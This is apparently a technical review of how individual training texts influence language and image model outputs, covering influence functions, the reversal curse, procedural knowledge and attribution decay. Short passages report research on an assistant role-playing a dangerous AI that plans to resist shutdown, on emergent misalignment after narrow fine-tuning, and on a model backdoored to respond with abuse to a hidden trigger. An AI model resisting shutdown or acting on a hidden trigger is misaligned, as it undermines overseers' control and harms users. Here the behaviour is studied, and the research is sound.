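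A language model trains only on predicting what comes next, so word order affects whether the two similarities occur together. In the reversed sentence, the model has to predict "Zorald" before any mention of Astrobia, so the output matches the query's but the input does not. When the model reaches the description, the input contains the name and the required outputs are words such as "President". The model therefore never has to predict the query's answer from the query's context.

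Grosse and colleagues offer a related explanation. A network processes the words it has read in its lower layers and forms its detailed predictions in its upper layers. Reading "George Washington" and predicting "George Washington" therefore use different parameters, and changing one set does not directly update the other. They caution that full training could still lead a model to generalise across word orders in a way that influence functions do not detect.

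### What training on reversed facts shows

Experiments that actually train models on facts in one order avoid that limitation. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts about fictitious celebrities. They used 30 facts for each order of name and description, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, and then asked questions in both directions. The accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter model was:

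| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model might learn to favour the correct name, but not enough to produce it, and accuracy wouldn't measure this partial learning. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data and found no detectable difference. This is close to what we would expect from the influence scores for Zorald Pfaff. Learning the name raises its probability in general, but training on the reversed fact doesn't link the name to the description.

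The failure persisted with other model sizes, a larger dataset and extra examples that appeared in both orders. Models could easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, but training on "A is B" did not store "B is A".

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

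*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse partly to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that even trillions of tokens of training data don't remove the problem. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare, so a rare fact may appear in only one order however large the corpus is. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models given the same amount of computation. That improvement supports the explanation based on next-token prediction, since the added training supplies the missing direction. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, for example in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026).

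These experiments make it unlikely that the word-order effect is just an error in the influence scores. They also show that relevance is a limited guide to influence, since a passage can state the exact fact in a query and still do almost nothing to help the model complete the query.

### Role-playing and imitation

An early version of Anthropic's assistant sometimes answered in the character of a dangerous AI. Besides the shutdown and superintelligence queries, Grosse and colleagues examined a query in which a user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down.

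For the paperclip and superintelligence queries, the top sequences on the 52-billion-parameter model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Several discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal at any cost. For the shutdown query, the top sequences were mainly science fiction about lifelike machines. On the 810-million-parameter model, the example for the paperclip query is the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The example for the superintelligence query includes a description of a game in which players gather resources, survive and defend themselves against hostile players.

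Grosse and colleagues interpret these results as imitation. On this view, the model learned from fiction and articles how such an AI is supposed to behave and responded accordingly. They found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, so the model would have to be imitating characters and ideas rather than particular wording.

The alternative is that the model worked out the behaviour by representing an agent with goals and planning how to achieve them. In that case, they would expect sequences about complex plans near the top of the list of influential sequences, but they saw none. They call this weak evidence against planning and do not rule it out. If a model had learned to plan from a very large number of examples, each example might have too little influence to reach the top. They prefer imitation because it explains the responses with fewer assumptions.

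The evidence may be weaker than this argument suggests. An article about an AI that resists shutdown is likely to produce activations similar to those of a response in which an AI resists shutdown, whether the response came from imitation or from planning. We would then expect such articles to rank highly under both hypotheses. The scores also leave out the attention layers and can't represent the formation of complex circuits, both of which might matter for planning. The lists do show that the pretraining data contained plenty of material from which a model could have learned the role.

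### How the examples were selected

Most of the sequences that Grosse and colleagues display had first passed their filter for spurious results. The filter uses the scores of a sequence's individual tokens and calculates

√(sum of squared token scores) / (sum of absolute token scores).

If *n* tokens have scores of equal size and the rest have none, the ratio is 1/√*n*, which is 1 for a single token, 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.04 for all 512. The filter marks a sequence as spurious if the ratio is above 2/3, so it removes only extreme cases, such as a sequence in which one token accounts for more than about two thirds of the total.

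The filter may make the published lists look more relevant, but it probably doesn't cause the difference between small and large models, because Grosse and colleagues applied the same threshold to both. If small models rely more on isolated words, the filter would remove more of their superficial matches and make small and large models look more alike.

The researchers also chose some examples by hand. For the paperclip query, they showed the fourth-ranked sequence on the largest model. For a query that continues a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, they showed the third-ranked sequence after filtering because it contains another binary search. For a word problem about selling hair clips, run on the smallest model, they skipped five sequences that mostly repeated tokens such as "add" and showed one about a lawsuit involving the clips on a lift cable. They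 disclosed these choices, but readers still can't judge from the examples how often a top-ranked sequence is relevant.

The crowdworkers' descriptions are more useful for that purpose because they include the sequences that the filter would have removed. The top-ranked sequence for each of the seven queries was about:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 6.4 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
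|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness trade | Allusions in the Book of Revelation | Commercial uses of AI | How AI handles new situations |
| Inflation | German shares and US jobs | Libertarian publications, rappers and North Korea | Economic measures, including the Consumer Price Index |
| First US president | Washington, DC, and George Washington | The last king of Rome | The television series *Doctor Who* |
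| Mount Doom | The first *Lord of the Rings* film | *The Lord of the Rings* and Indian rivers | Questions about Tolkien's books |
| Bullet without gravity | The same question about a bullet | Security companies and part of a physics problem | Forces on rockets and falling rocks |
| Binary search | Code for handling torrent files | Electric cars | A Python script on a web server |
| Babysitting wages | A German politician | Probabilities in cancer testing | A maths problem and news from Spain |

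The trend towards meaning is visible but uneven. For inflation, all six sequences listed for the largest model mention the Consumer Price Index, compared with one for the smallest model and none for the middle-sized model, which has 6.4 billion parameters. The middle-sized model's list includes a text on how lava flows inflate, which matches the word but not its meaning. The presidential query shows the opposite trend, with George Washington appearing in four of the six descriptions for the smallest model but only two of the six for the largest. Grosse and colleagues' statement that the most influential sequences consistently contain both the office and the name must therefore describe a filtered list.

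Grosse and colleagues report that the crowdworkers found most of the sequences relevant, but the instructions encouraged them to. The researchers told the workers that the texts may have influenced the chatbot, asked how each related to the query and warned that some connections might be subtle. One worker linked an article on photography to the bullet query because photographers take "shots". Another suggested that the dollar signs in a piece of code might explain its influence on the babysitting problem. The study reports no ratings of randomly chosen sequences, so it's unclear how often the workers would have found connections in those too.

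Some later writers have cited the study as evidence that influence depends on superficial wording, and others as evidence that it depends on meaning. Much of this disagreement comes from model size, since the first description fits most of the results for the 810-million-parameter model and the second fits most of those for the 52-billion-parameter model. Many attribution experiments, including those on GPT-2, use models much closer in size to the smaller one, so we should expect them to find matches of wording. For famous quotations, however, the top 100 sequences contained nearly identical passages for every model, because the model has to reproduce the exact wording.

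## How the influential set changes with what is asked

The kind of question also affects which training text is influential, even when the model and corpus stay the same. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with questions that require a calculation. They studied two Cohere language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data.

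### Facts and calculations

Each model answered 100 questions:

- 40 were factual, such as which mountain is the tallest and how tall it is. Each model got half of its factual questions right.
- 40 required reasoning. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points in 20 of these. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one.
- 20 were controls, which resemble the other questions but give the answer in the prompt. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope.

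The model could solve each reasoning task at least 80% of the time. The completions include every step the model wrote out, so the scores apply to those steps as well as the answer.

Ruis and colleagues took six documents from every batch of pretraining data, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They scored these with EK-FAC on the MLP layers, as Grosse and colleagues had done. They used 100,000 documents to estimate the curvature and set the damping factor to 0.1. The completions and query gradients came from fine-tuned models, while the curvature and document gradients came from the original models. This setup omits the extra curvature factor that multi-stage influence functions add for fine-tuning.

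To correct for length, they also divided each score by the completion's information content. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.002 per nat for a 50-nat completion and 0.02 per nat for a 5-nat completion.

### A worked example of procedural knowledge

Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, and it carries over to new cases. One of the arithmetic questions was (5 − 3) × 12. The smaller model first calculated 5 − 3 = 2, then 2 × 12 = 24.

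A model could answer a two-step arithmetic question with brackets by recalling the results of both steps from text that contains them. It could also have learned from calculations with other numbers to work out the brackets first and use the result in the next step. In that case, the influential documents should show the method, and the same documents should influence the answers to many arithmetic questions.

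The second most influential document for this question was a sheet of solved exercises on the order of operations. One exercise simplifies 8(6 − 2) ÷ 2(5 − 3) to 8(4) ÷ 2(2), so a reader who knows the notation can see that 5 − 3 is 2. The sheet was also among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which presumably did not involve 5 − 3. The top document for the question about the tallest mountain was a list of trivia answers that includes Mount Everest. It was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, even though it contains answers to several unrelated questions.

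### How far rankings agree between questions

For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the two lists of 5 million scores. With so many scores, even a correlation of 0.002 would be statistically significant, so its size matters more than its significance. The average correlation between factual questions was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one. The average was 0.32 between slope questions on the smaller model and 0.16 between linear-equation questions on the larger one.

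They also counted the pairs within each group that had a higher correlation than any between that group and a question outside it:

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
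| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

Not all of this agreement comes from a shared procedure. Ruis and colleagues concede that superficial similarities can mostly explain the correlations for linear equations. Formatting also matters for the slope questions. Two of them had a correlation of 0.89 on the larger model, and their completions differ only in the numbers. On the smaller model, two slope questions with the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one completion had fewer line breaks. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63. One asked for the chemical symbol for gold and the other for the name of a housefly larva, and both completions were short sentences with the answer in quotation marks.

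Nearly identical texts have nearly identical gradients, so two completions from the same template should have similar rankings whatever the model learned from. The control questions only partly address this, because they don't share a long template as the slope questions do. Even so, two controls about counting children and marbles had a correlation of 0.38.

The content of the top documents is therefore better evidence for procedural knowledge than the correlations are. For this analysis, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to reduce noise. Documents that show how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. Seven of these documents show the calculation in code and 13 in equations. One contains a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), which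 is the method the questions require, but it doesn't include the numbers from any of them.

The two models' rankings for the same question had an average correlation of only 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in the same words. Ruis and colleagues relate the low correlation to the finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. But a correlation over 5 million documents mostly reflects text with little connection to the question, and the rankings overlap more at the top than it suggests. The smaller model's top documents included 18 of the 20 that explain slopes, and the larger model's included 8, so at least 6 must have ranked highly for both.

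### Where the answers rank

Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question (the top 0.01%) for its answer. They used keywords and a larger language model, and checked the results by hand. For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as found if several documents together contained all the steps.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
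|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion | 30% | 0% |

The 7.4% is two questions, or 5% of all 40. The larger model's factual figure is probably lower because its questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

Ruis and colleagues searched part of the remaining sample to test whether this finding arose because the sample lacked the answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that gave the result of a step but ranked outside the top 500. They also found one complete answer, split between documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million, which places the second document among the most harmful.

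The contrast is smaller if we count single steps. On the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents that gave the result of a reasoning step were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 documents that answered a factual question. On the larger model, the figures were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. These shares are probably too high for the sample as a whole, since the search covered the top of each ranking more thoroughly. They still suggest that much of the gap between 55% and 7.4% comes from requiring every step of a calculation to rank highly. Documents that give the result of a step may also rank highly because they demonstrate arithmetic, so a high rank doesn't clearly distinguish recall from procedure.

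### How much one document counts

Documents usually had less influence per nat of completion on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Influence at a given rank also varied less between reasoning questions, and both differences were larger for the 35-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models depend less on any one document when they reason, and that a factual answer depends more on a few specific documents, which a random sample may or may not include.

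For the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, even though each document had less influence for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also think the result could be noise, because the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

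### The part played by code

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many pages about programming, was heavily over-represented for reasoning questions. Its share of the top 50 documents was 50 times its share of the training data for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger one. Between the top 5,000 and the top 50,000 documents, other code was about twice as common as expected for reasoning questions but only about half as common as expected for factual ones. For factual questions, Wikipedia's share of the top 50 was five to six times its share of the training data.

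Code was almost as over-represented among the documents that made the reasoning completions less likely as among those that made them more likely. The rankings alone therefore don't show whether adding more code to the training data would improve reasoning. Code was also over-represented for the reasoning controls, where the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, so code's influence can't come entirely from teaching calculation.

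### What the comparison leaves open

Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the training data, which is the most serious limitation they identify. If reasoning depends on documents so rare that the sample missed them, the low scores might describe only the less important documents. They consider this unlikely for simple subtraction and multiplication, especially because the top documents were clearly relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data and the attention layers, where some reasoning may take place. All their reasoning questions were mathematical, and they do not claim that models never recall memorised solutions.

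Ruis and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify examples that affect accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then removed 2,000 of them and retrained. Accuracy was 57% after random removal, 43% after removing the examples ranked highest by plain gradient similarity, and 38% after removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC. This supports using the scores to study how a set of fine-tuning examples affects accuracy, but not how a single pretraining document does.

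### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

For a grammatical rule, a training text can contain the construction that the rule governs, though there is no particular answer for it to contain. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that help a model learn a construction without containing it. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five small language models with 67 million parameters each. The models were trained on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and differed only in their starting values.

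The queries came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", for example, replacing "themselves" with "herself" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because the pronoun has to refer to the adults. For each pair, let

*m* = log *p*(grammatical sentence) − log *p*(ungrammatical sentence).

Dai and colleagues calculated each training sentence's influence on the average of −log σ(*m*), where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, in nats, and σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). The gradient weights each pair by σ(−*m*), which is 0.5 if the model has no preference and about 0.05 if it prefers the grammatical sentence by 3 nats. The scores therefore mainly reflect pairs where the model prefers the grammatical sentence weakly or not at all. Because *m* compares two nearly identical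 sentences, much of the influence of their shared words cancels out.

As Dai and colleagues recount, Patil and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that models could learn these phenomena without direct examples. Dai and colleagues used that study's filters to exclude such examples, then took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences for each phenomenon, about 2.5% of the corpus. They compared this indirect evidence with three other groups of 60,000:

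- random sentences matched for length and word frequency;
- the sentences with the highest BM25 scores against the words in the query pairs;
- random sentences that did contain the construction, for the five phenomena with enough of them.

Before filtering, sentences with the construction made up a median of 5.7% and a maximum of 34.1% of the top 60,000. They were more common at the top of some rankings, making up 90 of the top 100 for sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening".

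The indirect evidence shared much more structure with the queries than random sentences did, but only slightly more vocabulary, with average BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times as high. Each filter consists of several conditions, such as a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, and Dai and colleagues measured what fraction of these conditions each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this measure was informative, the indirect evidence scored between 1.3 and 62 times as high as random sentences, with a median of 4.7. One example of indirect evidence is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Its pronoun has to agree with "personalities", but it lacks the relative clause that makes the Victoria example difficult.

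Some of the evidence classed as indirect was more direct than that label suggests. For a few phenomena, the filters exclude a construction only when it uses words from BLiMP's lists. A sentence with "those products" therefore counts as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and its noun, because "products" is not on the list. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how often the filters missed examples.

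### Retraining without the indirect evidence

To test whether these sentences mattered, Dai and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained from the same starting values, with the remaining sentences in the same order. They then measured accuracy on sentence pairs that they had not used for scoring. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for the five phenomena that allowed all the comparisons:

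| Phenomenon | Full data | Without random group | Without BM25 group | Without direct group | Without indirect group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Agreement across a phrase such as "of lights" | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
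| Choice between "more than" and "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

For all 15 phenomena and all five starting points, removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing the random group. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon. Compared with the model trained on the full data, removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3.

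Removing direct evidence had a surprisingly small effect, but the comparison favours the indirect group. Dai and colleagues removed the most influential indirect sentences but only a random sample of direct ones, which left between 13% and 87% of the direct examples in the corpus. The results therefore don't show that an indirect sentence teaches a construction better than a direct example does.

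Accuracy sometimes fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. For sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", it fell from 55.4% to 6.3%. A model that had only lost its knowledge of the construction should have scored near 50%. The remaining training sentences probably favoured the ungrammatical wording, so the model preferred it once the most helpful sentences were removed. Dai and colleagues likewise warn that, where a model had barely learned a phenomenon, removing sentences may only shift its preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates.

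### Asking about a trait instead of an answer

A developer may want to know why a model has become malicious or flattering in general, and no single answer represents such a trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log-probability of an answer with a measure of the trait inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". If *v* is this direction and *a*(*x*) is the layer's activation on a text *x*, the strength of the trait is *v*ᵀ*a*(*x*). The gradient of this strength replaces the query gradient *q*, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. The score then estimates how much a training example would change the strength of the trait, so it is no longer measured in nats.

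Suppose an answer's log-probability rises equally with two features of the activation, harmful intent and legal language. In this invented case, training example A would increase harmful intent by 0.02 and leave legal language unchanged, while example B would increase legal language by 0.05 and leave harmful intent unchanged. B ranks first in a query about the answer, but A ranks first in a query about harmful intent. A query about one answer can retrieve generic text in this way because the loss covers every token in the answer, including those unrelated to harmful intent.

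In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model asked about revenge recommends buying a weapon and also discusses identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Ordinary influence functions scored features for legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence favored features for slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

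Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or incorrect solutions to maths problems, depending on the dataset. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate the answers for malice or flattery.

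Outside the medical dataset, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45, so changing the target of the query considerably changed the ranking of the same training data. Concept Influence identified the responsible examples better. Training on only the 10–20% of examples ranked most harmful could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset. The full insecure-code dataset produced a malice score of about 1 out of 100, while a subset selected by influence produced a score about ten times as high.

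Much simpler methods sometimes did as well. Replacing the curvature and the relation between the two texts' activation gradients with identity matrices reduces the score to the match between *v* and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The projection difference approximates this score by comparing the activation on the training answer with the activation on the model's own answer. The vector filter measures *v*ᵀ*a* on the training example. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. But the vector filter sometimes failed on the maths dataset, probably because an arithmetic mistake does not look malicious even when training on it makes the model more malicious.

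The vector filter worked best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions for very small subsets, though within the margin of error, and better once the subset exceeded 10% of the data. Its advantage therefore seems largest when the harmful examples don't resemble the behaviour they cause.

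The method also requires the researcher to choose the right direction. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to respond with abuse to a hidden trigger. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they found directions that had appeared only after this training. Scores based on these directions separated the abusive training examples from harmless ones with an average precision of about 0.95, where chance would give 0.5. Finding the right direction is likely to be harder in a large model with many new behaviours.

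### What the sets have in common

Figures for the four kinds of query are not directly comparable because the grammar study used much smaller models and Kowal and colleagues scored fine-tuning data. Only Ruis and colleagues compared facts with procedures in the same model.

Factual questions shared the fewest influential documents with other questions of their kind. A page on house flies ranked sixth for the question about their larvae but never reached the top ten for any other question. Questions that use the same procedure often shared documents, though the shared format of the completions accounts for part of this. Queries about the same trait may also share documents, since Kowal and colleagues got similar results whether they based their queries on the single most malicious answer or on the top five.

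Grammatical phenomena fall in between. Dai and colleagues found that the indirect evidence for two phenomena overlapped by 11.7% on average when both belonged to the same broad category, such as agreement, and by 5.8% when they belonged to different categories. Two random groups of this size would share 2.5%. Agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun shared 38% of its evidence with the same kind of agreement when an adjective separates the two words. Removing the evidence for either one reduced accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

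Some evidence is also shared across these categories. A rule about reflexive pronouns and a rule about verb agreement shared 14.1% of their evidence, probably because the test sentences for both contain relative clauses. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, factual and reasoning questions had little correlation, but both drew heavily on a collection of maths and trivia, whose share of the top 50 documents was 16 to 27 times its share of the training data. The two kinds of question may have drawn on different documents in the collection, or on the question-and-answer format that many of those documents probably share.

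## Why removing one sequence changes so little

In the grammar study, removing 60,000 sentences clearly made the models worse, but removing any one of them would probably have changed almost nothing. A single sequence can have a small effect for two reasons. It is one of *N* sequences, so the rest of the corpus can outweigh it. The model may also learn the same thing from other sequences, so an output can depend completely on a group of sequences but hardly at all on any one of them.

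### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which is also the output we want to explain. Each of *k* training sequences adds a loss of ½(θ − 1)², which pulls θ towards 1. A penalty of ½θ² pulls it towards 0. At the minimum, the derivative of the total is zero:

*k*(θ − 1) + θ = 0, and so θ = *k*/(*k* + 1).

With 100 sequences, θ is 100/101, or about 0.9901. With 99, it is 0.9900, so removing one sequence changes the output by about 0.0001, while removing all 100 changes it by about 0.99.

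| Sequences removed | Actual change in θ | Sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.0097 | 0.0050 |
| 90 | 0.081 | 0.0089 |
| 99 | 0.49 | 0.0098 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Removing even half of the sequences has little effect, because the remaining half keep θ close to 1. Most of the change comes when only a few sequences are left.

Even without redundancy, a sequence can have a small effect because it is one of *N*. Suppose only one sequence pulls θ towards 1, while 99 sequences on other subjects replace the penalty, and each pulls θ towards 0 with the same strength. θ settles at 0.01, and removing the one sequence moves it by 0.01. The effect is small because the model barely learned the output, and there is no group of supporting sequences whose removal would have a larger effect.

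### Why single effects do not add up

Group influence is the joint effect of adding or removing a set of sequences. In the example, the hundred individual effects add up to about 0.01, which is a hundredth of the effect of removing the whole group.

The leave-one-out effects don't add up to the total effect because each sequence's effect depends on how many others are already in the training set. If we add the sequences one at a time, the first raises θ by 0.5, the second by 0.17, the third by 0.08 and the hundredth by 0.0001. The leave-one-out effect of every sequence is also 0.0001, because it is measured with the other 99 present.

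Adding near-duplicates produces the opposite error. For a model that has seen none of the sequences, one copy raises θ by 0.5. Multiplying this by 100 gives a predicted rise of 50 for 100 copies, but the actual rise is 0.99.

Shapley values avoid both errors because they add up to the effect of the whole set. The hundred sequences are interchangeable, so each gets the same value, 0.0099, which is about a hundred times its leave-one-out effect.

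### Adding interactions to the influence score

An ordinary influence function estimates group influence by adding up the single scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples in the group. They work with a target *f* that should be low, such as the loss on test data. Their estimate of the change in *f* from removing a group *S* is

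(1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*f*ᵀ*u*ᵢ + (1/2*N*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(*i*, *j*), where κ(*i*, *j*) = *u*ᵢᵀ *H*(*f*) *u*ⱼ.

Here *u*ᵢ is *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*ᵢ), so *u*ᵢ/*N* estimates how the parameters move when example *i* is removed. *H*(*f*) is the curvature of the target. The interaction κ is positive if removing either example changes the target in a similar way, and negative if the two changes oppose each other.

When a group is added rather than removed, the first sum changes sign but the second does not. If the examples are helpful near-duplicates, the interaction term therefore moves both estimates in the right direction, increasing the estimated harm from removing them and reducing the estimated benefit from adding them.

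Interaction terms help less when the parameters move far. Take ½(θ − 1)² as the target in the one-parameter model. After training on one sequence, θ is 0.5 and the target is 0.125. The additive formula predicts that two more copies would lower the target by 0.25, twice its current value. Adding the interaction term reduces the predicted fall to 0.125, closer to the actual fall of 0.094. But when we remove all hundred sequences from the larger training set, the interaction term only raises the estimated increase in the target from 0.00010 to 0.00015, while the true increase is 0.5.

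The method fails here because it improves only the estimate of how the target responds when the parameters move, and still uses a linear estimate of how far they move. Basu and colleagues had earlier tried a second-order correction for the parameter movement, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable in neural networks.

Heo and colleagues tested their formula on six combinations of dataset and model. The datasets contained images or numerical measurements, and the models ranged from logistic regression to a small image network. They formed groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch without each group and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones. The additive estimate's rank correlation with the actual changes ranged from strong to near zero. Including the interaction term gave the best correlation in all six cases, with gains of up to 0.67. But rank correlation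 doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, and none of the models was a language model.

They also used the formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 instruction examples, they selected 5% for each of seven tasks, choosing one example at a time and penalising overlap with those already chosen. The average test score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest individual scores. On a set of school maths problems, the examples with the highest individual scores gave 19% accuracy, while random selection gave 47%. Individually useful examples can evidently make a poor training set if they repeat one another.

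### Attribution decay in image generators

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured the effects of individual training examples by removing them completely. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps.

One method avoids retraining by dividing the model into an ensemble. Each member trains on a different, overlapping part of the data, and the ensemble averages the members' outputs at every step. To remove a training picture's influence, researchers switch off every member that trained on it, then generate the image again from the same noise.

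With four members, for example, each picture could be assigned to a different pair. Removing the picture assigned to members 1 and 2 means dropping those two members and keeping members 3 and 4. Every other picture was assigned to at least one of the remaining members, because no two pictures share the same pair. Four members provide only six pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly as members are added. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), used 22 members for most ensembles, which is enough to distinguish up to 705,432 pictures.

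In the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they found the removal that changed it most and called the size of that change the counterfactual radius. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law, and they call this attribution decay. The power law fit differences between pixels (*R*² = 0.85) better than differences in content measured with another network (*R*² = 0.59).

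The removed unit was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the pictures of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. The radius was smaller for the largest training set in each category. The evidence for artists is the weakest because the two ensembles used different art collections, so the kind of picture varied along with the amount of data.

Each removal also switches off part of the ensemble, which could change an image regardless of what data those members were trained on. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test by retraining ordinary diffusion models on images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on 256 images, another on 1,024, and 1,280 more that each left out a single image from one of those sets. The radius was again smaller for the larger training set.

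Another test separates the effect of redundancy from the effect of each image being a smaller share of a larger training set. Dai and Gifford divided the handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so each removal took out about 1% of the data, or two or three images from a training set of 256 and about 85 from a training set of 8,192. The radius still fell as the training set grew, so each image's smaller share cannot fully explain the drop.

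The one-parameter model behaves the same way. Removing 1 of 100 sequences moves θ by 0.0001, while removing 100 of 10,000 moves it by 0.000001. Both remove 1% of the sequences, but the larger set has more sequences left with the same information.

Even when the radius was small, something usually changed. Dai and Gifford used a model that produced only black and white pixels and found that 14 of 3,731 images stayed identical under every removal.

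Resemblance also became a less reliable guide to influence as the training set grew. For one image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training picture was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work from the training set left the image largely unchanged. For another image, from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the closest match's painter had a much larger effect.

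### What attribution decay means for credit

Dai and Gifford point out that unattributability could seem to refute a claim of copyright infringement. The claimant usually has to show that the company had access to the work, and the company could reply that its model would have produced the same image without that work. Dai, interviewed by Yavuz (2026) for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, objected to using this reply against every artist, because the model would not exist if none of the artworks had been available.

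The reply works for each artist separately but not for all of them together. In the one-parameter model, removing any one of the hundred contributors makes no noticeable difference, yet the output comes entirely from the hundred. A payment scheme based on leave-one-out effects would pay them almost nothing, while one based on Shapley values would divide the full amount equally among them. The experiment cannot show which is fairer. Yavuz also notes that a company might still be liable for using the works in training even if no output can be traced to any of them.

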